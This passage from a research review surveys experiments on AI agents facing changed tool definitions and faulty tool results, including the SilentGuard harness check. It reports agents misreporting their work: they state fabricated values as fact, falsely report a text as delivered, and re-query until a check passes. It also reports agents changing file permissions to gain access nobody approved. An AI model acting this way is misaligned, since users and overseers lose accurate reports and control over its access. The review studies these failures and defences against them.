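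The three leading models started almost level, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost much less than the others. Llama's steady score does not mean that it adapted well, because it mostly failed the tasks with the original tools too. To separate the two cases, the benchmark also computes an Evolutionary Competency Score,

ECS = (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *U*</sub> (μ<sub>*u*</sub> − σ<sub>*u*</sub>),

where *U* is the set of tasks, and μ<sub>*u*</sub> and σ<sub>*u*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of a model's three scores on task *u*. Opus scores 6.09, Sonnet 5.22, GPT-5.4 5.20 and Llama 3.56. The formula ignores the order of the scores, so a model that improves from 5 to 6 to 7 gets the same result as one that declines from 7 to 6 to 5. The separate scores are therefore more informative.

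Agreement with human experts reduces the concern about using an AI judge. Three experts ranked each agent's attempts at the same task across the three stages, and DeepSeek-Chat's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the agent's model. The size and realism of the modifications are harder to assess. The researchers instructed Claude to "make maximum functional/contextual changes" within the server's purpose, which few human developers would try to do in every release. They compared numerical representations of the code and found that the edits resembled real ones, but this comparison doesn't measure how many such edits an agent would meet in practice.

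The paper also tests the three leading models on 86 tasks using 50 real historical versions of the servers. All three scored lower on the old versions than on the current ones: 6.63 against 7.56 for GPT-5.4, 6.47 against 7.33 for Sonnet, and 7.10 against 7.40 for Opus. The paper presents this as confirmation that real evolution causes the same problem. But servers usually gain tools over time, so some old versions may have lacked a function that the task needed. The test shows that agents do best on the version their tasks were written for, so it is weaker evidence of harm from updates than the paper suggests.

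The same bias may explain part of the main result, because the researchers screened the tasks for whether agents could solve them with the original tools. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Opus still scored 6.77 after five rounds, so most of the work must have remained possible.

### Which modifications hurt

On a ten-point scale, adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96, adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. The score rose slightly when parameters were removed (0.08) and when a tool was replaced (0.10). The other five kinds of modification all lowered the score.

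These figures from *MCPEvol-Bench* are rough because a server usually went through several modifications, and the researchers divided the change in score equally among them. If the museum added `search_loans` and also removed a parameter, each modification would be assigned half the loss, even if the new tool had caused all of it. Claude also chose modifications to suit each server, so the kinds of modification were not randomly assigned. The large difference between additions and removals is still suggestive, and it is consistent with the single-call experiments, in which added tools also did harm.

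The mistakes were different from those of Qwen3.5-9B. For the three leading models, invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or stopping too early, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's result, each rose by about 35%. (The paper gives 34.1% and 35.6%, but assigns them to the two kinds of error in one order in its introduction and in the opposite order later.)

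In one published case, a train-ticket tool gained two optional parameters, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`. With the original tool, GPT-5.4 found the trains and scored 10. With the new version, it set both prices to zero, received no trains, repeated similar calls and scored 4. The call fitted the schema, so validation would not have caught it. The agent's old call, which left out both parameters, would still have worked. Li and colleagues saw in some models the same pattern of filling in every visible field.

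In another case, a reworded parameter description included accurate advice that the agent could look up station codes with a second tool. Before the change, the agent had searched all trains between Beijing and Shanghai. Afterwards, it looked up only one station in each city and missed the trains that used other stations.

A case with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less convincing. After a tool for fetching web pages got a new description, the agent added settings the site did not accept to a web address. It then published a page of old papers when the user had asked for the latest five. The benchmark attributes the mistake to the new description, but one pair of runs can't rule out that the agent would have made the same mistake with the old one.

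The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with extra components on the servers that had been through five rounds. Reflection, in which an agent reviews its own attempts, raised the score from 6.24 to 6.60. A planning component raised it to 6.52, and a memory of routines from earlier work raised it to 6.71. Even memory recovered less than half of the 0.99 points lost. The components evidently improve the agent, but it is unclear whether they make it more robust to change, because the paper doesn't report their effect on the original servers, where they might have helped just as much.

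### Why the results differ

The schema changes behind the 0.7-point loss were much smaller than the server changes behind the 13.7% decline. They renamed or reordered the arguments of one tool. An average task in *MCPEvol-Bench* uses nearly four servers, so five rounds of changes on each would amount to about 19 modifications, made by a model instructed to change as much as possible. The two figures also measure different things. The first is a drop in the share of single calls that match an answer key, and the second is a relative fall in a judge's score.

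The content of a change can matter more than its size. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the tools, instructions or earlier context in long professional and office tasks, and grouped the tool changes by type for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while adding a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the reverse order, but they had added stale examples and promotional language to the descriptions. The new descriptions in *AgentPerturb* could be false, for instance stating that a file reader worked only with certain file types. A false description does not cause an error when the tool runs, so the agent gets no sign that the description is wrong. The groups are too small for a firm ranking, since the losses correspond to about four of 19 tasks and one of 23.

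Long tasks also reveal mistakes that don't show up in single-call tests. A model may call the train tool correctly, misread an empty result and then base the rest of its work on that misreading. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, spread over 13 tasks. In each run, some part of the input (instructions, context or tools) had been altered, and the model had completed the same task with the original input. In 13 of the 30 runs, the first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. But a longer task also gives the agent a chance to recover, as the agent with the Premier League table could have done.

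The studies also differ in whether the tool's function changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept it fixed, while many of the modifications in *MCPEvol-Bench* added or moved functions. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) includes a test in which a tool for querying a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) stopped accepting inexact identifiers and required exact ones. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost 17.8 points when it planned one step at a time, but 7.8 when it planned the whole sequence in advance. In many of the study's other comparisons, the loss was below five points.

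*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares the effects of changing a tool's interface and changing its output, using single tool calls by seven models. The models' main weakness was handling altered output, so an experiment that changes only names and descriptions may miss the more damaging part of an update.

The effect of a model's strength is less clear. In the single-call experiments, the small Granite 3.1 declined the most when tools were added, but GPT-4o-mini declined much less under interface drift than Qwen3.5-9B did. On the modified servers, the weakest models barely declined because their scores were already low, and Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly three times as large a share of its score as Opus 4.6.

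Xu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, combining all their types of alteration. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend could be due to chance. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score and Opus 5 lost 15.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the study's general capability index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% on the same tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks and one run of each version, but a gap that wide means a developer can't infer an agent's robustness from its general capability score.

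## Experiments in which tools fail or return wrong results

An agent that understands a tool's definition can still mislead its user if the tool returns a wrong result. Audits such as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* found real services that return incomplete or wrong data without an error. Researchers test how agents handle such results through fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return a wrong value. Agents usually notice explicit errors but miss many wrong values that look normal. When they do notice a wrong value, they often fail to repair the damage.

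### One session run three ways

Suppose a user asks what share of the museum's Roman objects is made of glass. The agent has found that there are 2,080 Roman objects and now requests the number made of glass. The experimenters save the session at this point and continue it three times from the saved copy, changing only the result of this call.

| The catalogue returns | A good outcome | A bad outcome |
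|---|---|---|
| 312, the correct count | The agent answers 15% | The agent makes a mistake of its own |
| "Request timed out" | It tries again and answers 15%, or says that it could not get the count | It invents a count |
| 231, with a success status | It checks the count and answers 15% | It answers 11% |

The first run shows how well the agent does when nothing goes wrong. Comparing it with the second shows how much a visible failure lowers performance, and comparing the second with the third shows how much the error message helped.

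The result also depends on how long the fault lasts. The benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026) independently varies whether the tool returns an error and whether the fault goes away. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the error could recur on up to three calls. A test with one brief fault may therefore make an agent look more reliable than it would be during a real outage.

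### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, including travel booking, share trading and file management. The trials used three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the two versions of Qwen3. Each pair has a reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before it acts, and an ordinary version. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and none was among the strongest models when the paper appeared in October 2026.

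A program between the agent and its tools injected at most one fault per trial:

- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the program reports that the tool is unavailable.
- **Schema drift:** the call fails with an unknown-argument error, as if the museum had renamed a parameter.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds, but a number is 20% to 60% off, a list lacks an item, or a field has the wrong content.

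The analysis excluded trials in which the agent never called the affected tool, leaving 1,694. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the call, the result and the agent's next words. The model was not told which trials had a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
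| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one point of each other, although each requires a different repair. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than the content of the result. That is a little too strong, because agents still raised concern about wrong values more than twice as often as about correct ones.

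The 26.8% matters because some agents would have reported a problem whatever the tool returned. Let *b* be this rate of false alarms, *d* the rate at which agents report a problem after a fault, and *g* the share of faults they detect among the trials without a false alarm. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, then *d* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*g*, and so

*g* = (*d* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

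By this rough calculation, the agents detected 88% of explicit errors and 44% of wrong values. The figures also rely on a model's imperfect judgements, which matched a human coder's in 86% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan also told the two Claude versions to check briefly, after each call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) had found that a short warning improved detection, but its models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem during a longer task.

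### Why two fault-free runs are the right comparison

Kraishan judged whether an agent had recovered from a fault by comparing the final state of the simulated services with the state that the same model left after a run without a fault. This way, failures on tasks that the model can't do anyway aren't attributed to the fault. But an agent may take different steps each time, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

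A fault can be considered harmful only if it pushes agreement below the 63.3% baseline. After a timeout, agents reached the reference state in 59.6% of trials. This is 3.7 points below the baseline, a difference that may be due to chance. Comparing the result with perfect agreement instead would make the timeout's effect look like a drop of about 40 points.

| Fault | Reached the reference state | Extra steps |
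|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Schema drift | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan attributes this to the fact that retrying cannot bring back a lost tool, but also says that each fault occurs only once and that later calls behave normally. If that includes the missing tool, some agents may have failed because they believed the message that the tool was missing and never tried it again.

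Wrong values can still do harm despite the similar figure for silent corruption, because this measure checks the state of the services and the fault changed only what the agent read. If an agent wrongly tells its user that 11% of the Roman objects are glass, the catalogue is in the same state as after a correct answer, so the measure would count the trial as a recovery.

The reasoning versions noticed 9.3 points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, yet they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. A changed action could be as small as a new argument for the same tool, so it wasn't necessarily a better plan. Qwen3 had by far the largest gap in noticing, at 16.6 points, while DeepSeek's 4.0 could be chance. The reasoning models may also have settled a doubt in their private reasoning and not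 mentioned it afterwards. Results from three pairs of older models can't show that reasoning makes agents less observant in general, but they don't support choosing a reasoning model for its caution.

### The same wrong value at the same point

Kraishan's agents reached each fault by different routes, so they had different information when they met it. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difference with the three-way design. They recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows that a company already used, and chose 167 points where an intermediate value affected the final answer. Each agent received the recording up to a chosen point, ending in the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure, and then continued freely.

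In one example, a tool summarises the interests of a user who mainly watches local football. One of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and an updated version of the tool labels the user's interest "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is valid, but a recommendation based on it would be wrong.

The October 2026 study tested ten models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were among the most capable in any of these fault-injection experiments.

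| Model | Success with correct value | With explicit failure | With wrong value | Noticed the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Range of all ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Of the ten models, Opus did best when it inherited a wrong value, keeping just over half of its normal success rate. The weakest model kept about a third. Explicit failures also lowered success rates, but for every model the drop was smaller than with wrong values.

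The rates of noticing are much lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, partly because the criterion is stricter: an agent had to identify the anomaly and act on it. The agent also received the wrong value from a recording instead of making the tool call itself, which may have made it less likely to question the result.

When the agent noticed a problem, it succeeded in 65.5% of runs if it called the source tool again and in 38.7% if it did not. The researchers examined 147 runs with such a repeated call. The agent got the correct value in 87 of them, and in the other 60 it got a value that matched neither the correct nor the wrong one.

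Some agents then lost the correction. One recovered the right timestamps for a live broadcast and used them in its next call, but then invented its own definition of the "opening warm-up" and selected the wrong final comment.

The kind of error also mattered. Agents noticed 34% of numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. With those wrong categories, they kept 18% of their normal success. A category such as "blockchain" looks normal unless the agent compares it with what the user watches.

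Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger instruction than Kraishan's, telling three models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to reflect, in a separate step, on whether to verify it. All three noticed more errors and called the source tool again more often, and GLM-5.2 more than tripled its repeated calls. Final success improved only modestly, and not at all for Opus.

### Accepting a value and checking it

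In *RITE*, a repeated call to a recorded tool returns the correct value, so an agent can usually recover from a wrong result by calling the tool again. A real tool, however, may return the same wrong result every time. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (September 2026), Tao and Yin studied both situations with a benchmark called ToxicBench.

The agents answered questions about small data tables. Suppose a user asks which store had the highest revenue. In the table, it is Store B, with $450,000, but a program between the agent and the tool changes the tool's result to Store A, with the same amount. The table itself stays correct, so the agent can find the error by reading the original rows, but not by checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable figure.

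Tao and Yin distinguish an agent that accepts a wrong answer without questioning or checking it from one that makes a new, relevant tool call but still accepts the answer. The table shows results on 34 numerical tasks with the agent framework LangGraph. The last column covers only runs in which the altered value reached the agent.

| Model | Correct with normal results | Correct with altered results | Accepted the wrong value unchecked |
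|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 32% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 38% | 68% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-35B are small models. The framework around the model also had a large effect, since GPT-5.4-mini got 62% right with altered tool results in another framework, smolagents. On the full set of 118 tasks, the GPT agents lost 26 to 39 points, depending on the framework.

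The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, a second attempt. With one attempt, it answered 89% of the 118 tasks correctly despite the altered results. A second attempt from scratch raised this to 100%. When the researchers instead included the first answer in the second attempt and told the model to verify it, the model answered only 90% correctly. Adding a checklist of common errors raised this to 97%.

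These figures do not show that verifying is worse than starting again. The program altered only the first suitable result, so any second attempt could receive correct data. The automatic scoring also seems to have penalised the verified answers. On a sample of 20 tasks, it gave them 80%, while human judges gave them 100%.

Checking helped much less when later results could be wrong too. In 101 of 1,572 runs with repeated alterations, an agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one result was unaltered, but the automatic analysis could match only one of those results to the correct answer.

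A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence, using 24 tasks on public datasets, each run twice. When the second stage received correct data, starting again succeeded in all 48 runs and reviewing the first answer succeeded in 47. When all the relevant data were wrong, both methods failed in all 48.

### What an agent could have caught

Whether a missed error counts against an agent depends on where the evidence of the error was. If the catalogue returns 231 and the agent knows nothing else about the museum's glass, a careful person in its position would also answer 11%.

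| Contrary evidence | In the catalogue | In an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the conversation | The count is 31, but the same response lists 50 records | A tool reports more fuel than the tank can hold |
| One more call away | The count is 231, but a second search gives 312 | A tool names the wrong store once and the right one afterwards |
| Out of reach | Every search gives 231 | Every result about the store is wrong |

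A test of whether an agent notices a wrong tool result is fair only if the evidence of the error is already in the conversation. If the agent has to make another call to get the evidence, the test measures whether it routinely checks important results, which takes time and money. If the agent cannot get the evidence, it can at most say where its figure came from. A safeguard outside the model might do better if it has information that the agent lacks.

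Some of Kraishan's wrong values contradicted the conversation, such as the impossible fuel level, but a number that is 20% off may not contradict anything. The 41% of wrong values that agents missed therefore includes an unknown share that no agent could have noticed.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by excluding values that had once been correct but were now out of date, because the agent had no dated evidence to compare them with. In all the remaining cases, the agent could get the correct value by making another call, but some wrong values may have given it no reason to do so. The low rates of noticing errors are therefore partly a result of the test's design. It is harder to excuse the runs in which an agent noticed the error, obtained correct data and still gave a wrong answer.

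The objection also can't explain all the failures in ToolRobustBench. Zheng and colleagues removed fields or context from tool results in 144 test cases and asked an annotator whether the answer could still be recovered in 60 of them. The annotator found it at least partly recoverable in all the lightly damaged results, 70% of the moderately damaged ones and 35% of the heavily damaged ones. The share of cases that at least one tested model solved was 48%, 52% and 2% at those three levels. The true gap between people and models is probably smaller, because a partly recoverable answer may still be impossible to give in full, but the models evidently failed to use some of the evidence available to them.

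### Wrong answers stated as fact

When a tool fails, an agent that admits it has no answer does far less harm than one that makes an answer up. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often each happens in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They tested agents under nine kinds of fault, on 30 tasks that used real files, small databases, a command line and a local web server. They compared every final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

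The experiment had 2,100 runs with an assigned fault. The two Llama models date from 2024.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

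The type of fault mattered at least as much as the model. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs where it was triggered.

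The researchers kept the affected call the same and changed only what it returned, to separate the effect of a result's content from that of the fault's other properties. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with incomplete data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. The difference between incomplete data and the message was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for the 8B Llama (37% and 33%).

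Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. They report that agents which retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those which retried at most once. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because incomplete data never produce a visible failure, so all runs with incomplete data fall into the group with few retries. The experiment that changed only the content of the result is much better evidence.

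"Fabricated" may also be the wrong word for the $32,000. The agent added up the rows it received, and nothing in the response marked them as incomplete. Every task offered another route to the correct answer, but the agent may have seen no reason to take it. An instruction never to invent values lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for incomplete data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

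When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, but Kraishan's ordinary models could still comment on a result before acting, and these agents could not. A short written thought may be enough to catch a doubtful result, and a longer one may add little. The studies also used different measures, since Kraishan's judge looked for stated concern and Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer.

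Explicit errors can lead to false reports too. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which tested models from 2024 and 2025, describes a user who asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The message tool returned an error saying that it could retrieve only recent history. The agent could have asked for fewer messages, but it texted the first person in the user's contacts and reported that the message had been delivered. The reasoning models in that benchmark handled errors about 11% better than average.

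False reports of this kind also occur outside tests. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites an incident in which an agent in a deployed system mistook a saved error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions on 24 tasks where the system denied access to it, and DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers count this as repairing the environment. On a real system, somebody may have set those permissions on purpose, and an agent that changes them gives itself access that nobody approved.

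### Tools that stop working during a session

In most of these experiments, a fault affects one call or one tool, but an agent may also have to abandon a tool that has worked until then. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (July 2026), Ye adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ye gave agents three groups of equivalent scheduling tools that differed only in name and description. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others returned only a failure notice.

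Each session lasted 90 turns. The first group worked at the start, and the second worked from turn 16. After turn 40, Ye continued each saved session in three ways: the second group kept working, the first group started working again, or the third group worked for the first time. The table shows the share of turns after turn 40 in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | Second group keeps working | First group works again | Third group works for the first time |
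|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Ye calls the change silent because nobody announces it, but each call to the wrong group of tools fails visibly, so the agents had the evidence they needed to notice it. Many still kept their old routine, particularly when the only working tools were ones that had always failed before.

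GPT-5.5 did best because it often called several groups in the same turn, not because it identified the right one. To measure precision, Ye multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

Φ = *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × … × *s*<sub>*K*</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share after change *k*. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, against 0.38 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Calling spare tools is a reasonable precaution when they only look things up, although it adds delay and cost. With tools that send messages or make bookings, the same habit could carry out an action twice. The test doesn't measure this risk, because it blocked such actions unless the user had asked for them.

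Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Unlike Kraishan's request to check every result, this instruction tied a specific action to an event the agent could see. It raised the scores of the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely helped the weaker models, with MiMo-V2.5 going from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32.

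## Checking tool results outside the model

When Kraishan told agents to check every tool result, they caught no more wrong values than before. The harness could check results instead, since it handles every result before the model reads it. It can send extra requests, compare the answers, and either warn the model or withhold the result. Dip and colleagues tested both warning and withholding in November 2026, in the most direct study so far of whether the model or the harness should decide if a result can be used. Their safeguard, SilentGuard, withholds a count when a check shows that the tool did not answer the request correctly.

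### An invariant for counts

An invariant is a relation that must hold between the answers of any correctly working tool. For counts, SilentGuard uses

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A),

where *N* is the number that the tool returns for a query. Suppose the museum holds 120 amber objects, 45 of them Roman, and its search tool can also exclude a period. When an agent asks for Roman amber, the harness sends two more queries, one for amber that is not Roman and one for all amber.

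| How the catalogue treats "roman" | Roman amber | Amber that is not Roman | Sum | All amber | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores the filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Reads it as "romanesque" | 20 | 100 | 120 | 120 | Passes |

In the last row, the user gets 20 instead of 45, but the check passes. Every amber object either is Romanesque or isn't, so the two counts add up to 120, as they would for any condition that the catalogue applies consistently. The invariant can therefore show that a filter was ignored, but not that the filter means what the user intended.

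The harness has to repeat the test for each filter. If the catalogue applied the period but ignored the material, the test above would compare Roman and non-Roman objects of every material with the whole collection, and the sum would still be right. A query with *k* filters therefore needs 2*k* extra queries.

The check can also reject a correct count. If eight amber objects have no recorded period, a database may leave them out of both groups, so 45 + 67 gives 112, eight short of the total. The total may also change between queries. The invariant held on all 25 queries the researchers sent to live services, but that is a small sample.

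### Warning the model or withholding the number

The main experiment used seven open-weight models, including Phi-4, Llama 3.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. They answered 36 questions about how many of 400 invented records matched two or three conditions. The server returned only a count, so the agents could not inspect the records. In the runs with a fault, the server mishandled queries in one of six ways, such as dropping the last filter or adding one to the count. The fault affected every call, so repeating a query did not help.

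When a count fails the check, SilentGuard goes through these steps:

1. It repeats the call once and checks the new result.
2. If that fails too, it removes the number and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent still reports a count that has not passed, the harness rejects the answer, at most twice.
4. After that, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

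The table compares this with milder uses of the same check. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault.

| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, whose prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
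| Accepts only checked counts, but leaves the failed number visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| Withholds the failed number (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Warnings alone had little effect, although the agents evidently read them. In a test with an earlier version of the check, agents mentioned the warning in 40% of the wrong answers they gave after receiving one.

Most of SilentGuard's improvement over a plain warning came with permission to abstain. Its message tells the agent that it may decline to give a count, which the plain warning does not. The error rate was 70.1% with the plain warning, 18.2% with a warning and permission, and 1.7% with SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues conclude from the difference between 70.1% and 1.7% that enforcement is the main factor, but this overstates its effect, and the fairer comparison is between 18.2% and 1.7%. Enforcement did make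 the outcome much less dependent on the model. With a warning and permission, the models' error rates ranged from 0% to 59%, while with SilentGuard none exceeded 4%.

Allowing an agent to abstain is not enough if it has no evidence of a fault. With a prompt that urged caution and allowed abstention, but without the check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Withholding suspect results also fails without such evidence. When another model judged each result and the harness withheld every result the judge called suspect, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. Once the judge could also see the harness's extra queries, withholding suspect results reduced this to 6.1%, but giving the agent the judge's verdict only as advice left 71.2% wrong.

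Hiding the number that failed the check also helped. When agents could see it, they often kept querying until another query passed, then reported that query's count. About half of the wrong answers in that condition arose this way.

### The same faults with GPT-5.6

Three GPT-5.6 models were almost as easy to mislead. Their average rate of wrong answers was 70.2% without a safeguard and 0.5% with SilentGuard.

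| Wrong answers under faults | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without help but made the best use of a warning, so a warning may be nearly enough for a model like Sol. Developers would have to test this for each model, because Terra and Luna often ignored the same warning.

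Warnings also seemed to make these models worse on tasks without a fault, where correct answers fell from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, 98.1% of answers were correct. The drop with warnings is hard to explain, since the check raised no false alarms on fault-free queries when the researchers ran it without a model. All three researchers are affiliated with the biotechnology company Genentech and ran these tests on its internal platform. The company does not allow the release of the logs, so outsiders cannot look for the cause.

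The check was far more useful when the harness ran it than when the researchers told the GPT-5.6 models to run it themselves. Given that instruction, the models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but they answered just 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

### A simpler check on real services

The experiment on nine public research APIs used documentation that gave one filter name slightly wrong. With SilentGuard, the open-weight models' wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and their correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The three GPT-5.6 models' wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

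This result came from a check on parameter names, not from the count invariant. Before sending a call, the harness compared the call's parameter names with the API's published list. If a name was not on the list, the harness rejected the call and showed the agent the permitted names. With this check alone, 21.0% of the open-weight models' answers were wrong, about the same as with the full system. The check catches an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the agent can often correct the name and get the right count.

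The parameter check worked much better on some services than on others. With SilentGuard, 38.6% of answers were still wrong on the four APIs that the researchers chose first, compared with 7.4% on the five they added later. Three of the first four expect filters inside a search string, so a list of parameter names is little help with them.

When the documentation for iNaturalist instead gave the correct filter name but the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. SilentGuard could still detect that the date was ignored, because changing it left the count the same. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers made up only 2.9% because the agents mostly abstained.

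Many of the remaining errors could not have been caught by any invariant. The researchers tested the count invariant on the agent's last query for 60 wrong answers across six of the APIs, and it would have caught eight. In another 38, the agent had written the wrong query for the user's need, such as one with plain words in place of a field, and the invariant held because the API answered that query consistently.

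### What abstention costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong counts but rarely recovers the right ones. Dip and colleagues measure this trade-off by coverage, the share of runs that end in an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. When a quarter of runs have a fault, unguarded agents have 90% coverage and 24.6% risk, while agents with SilentGuard have 67% coverage and 3.3% risk. Over 1,000 questions, SilentGuard would avoid about 200 wrong answers and lose roughly 35 correct ones.

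Whether this is a good bargain depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose it does λ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and an abstention counts as zero. A method's score is then *c* − λ*w*, where *c* and *w* are its shares of correct and wrong answers. On the runs with a fault, SilentGuard scores higher than no safeguard when

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19.

Withholding an answer is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Most people who ask for an exact count would accept that a wrong one does that much harm, though a user who wants only a rough figure might disagree.

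The trade-off is less favourable for faults that the check was not designed to catch. After fixing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, while correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.54 for these faults. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that satisfied the invariant, such as a search that matched word stems instead of exact values.

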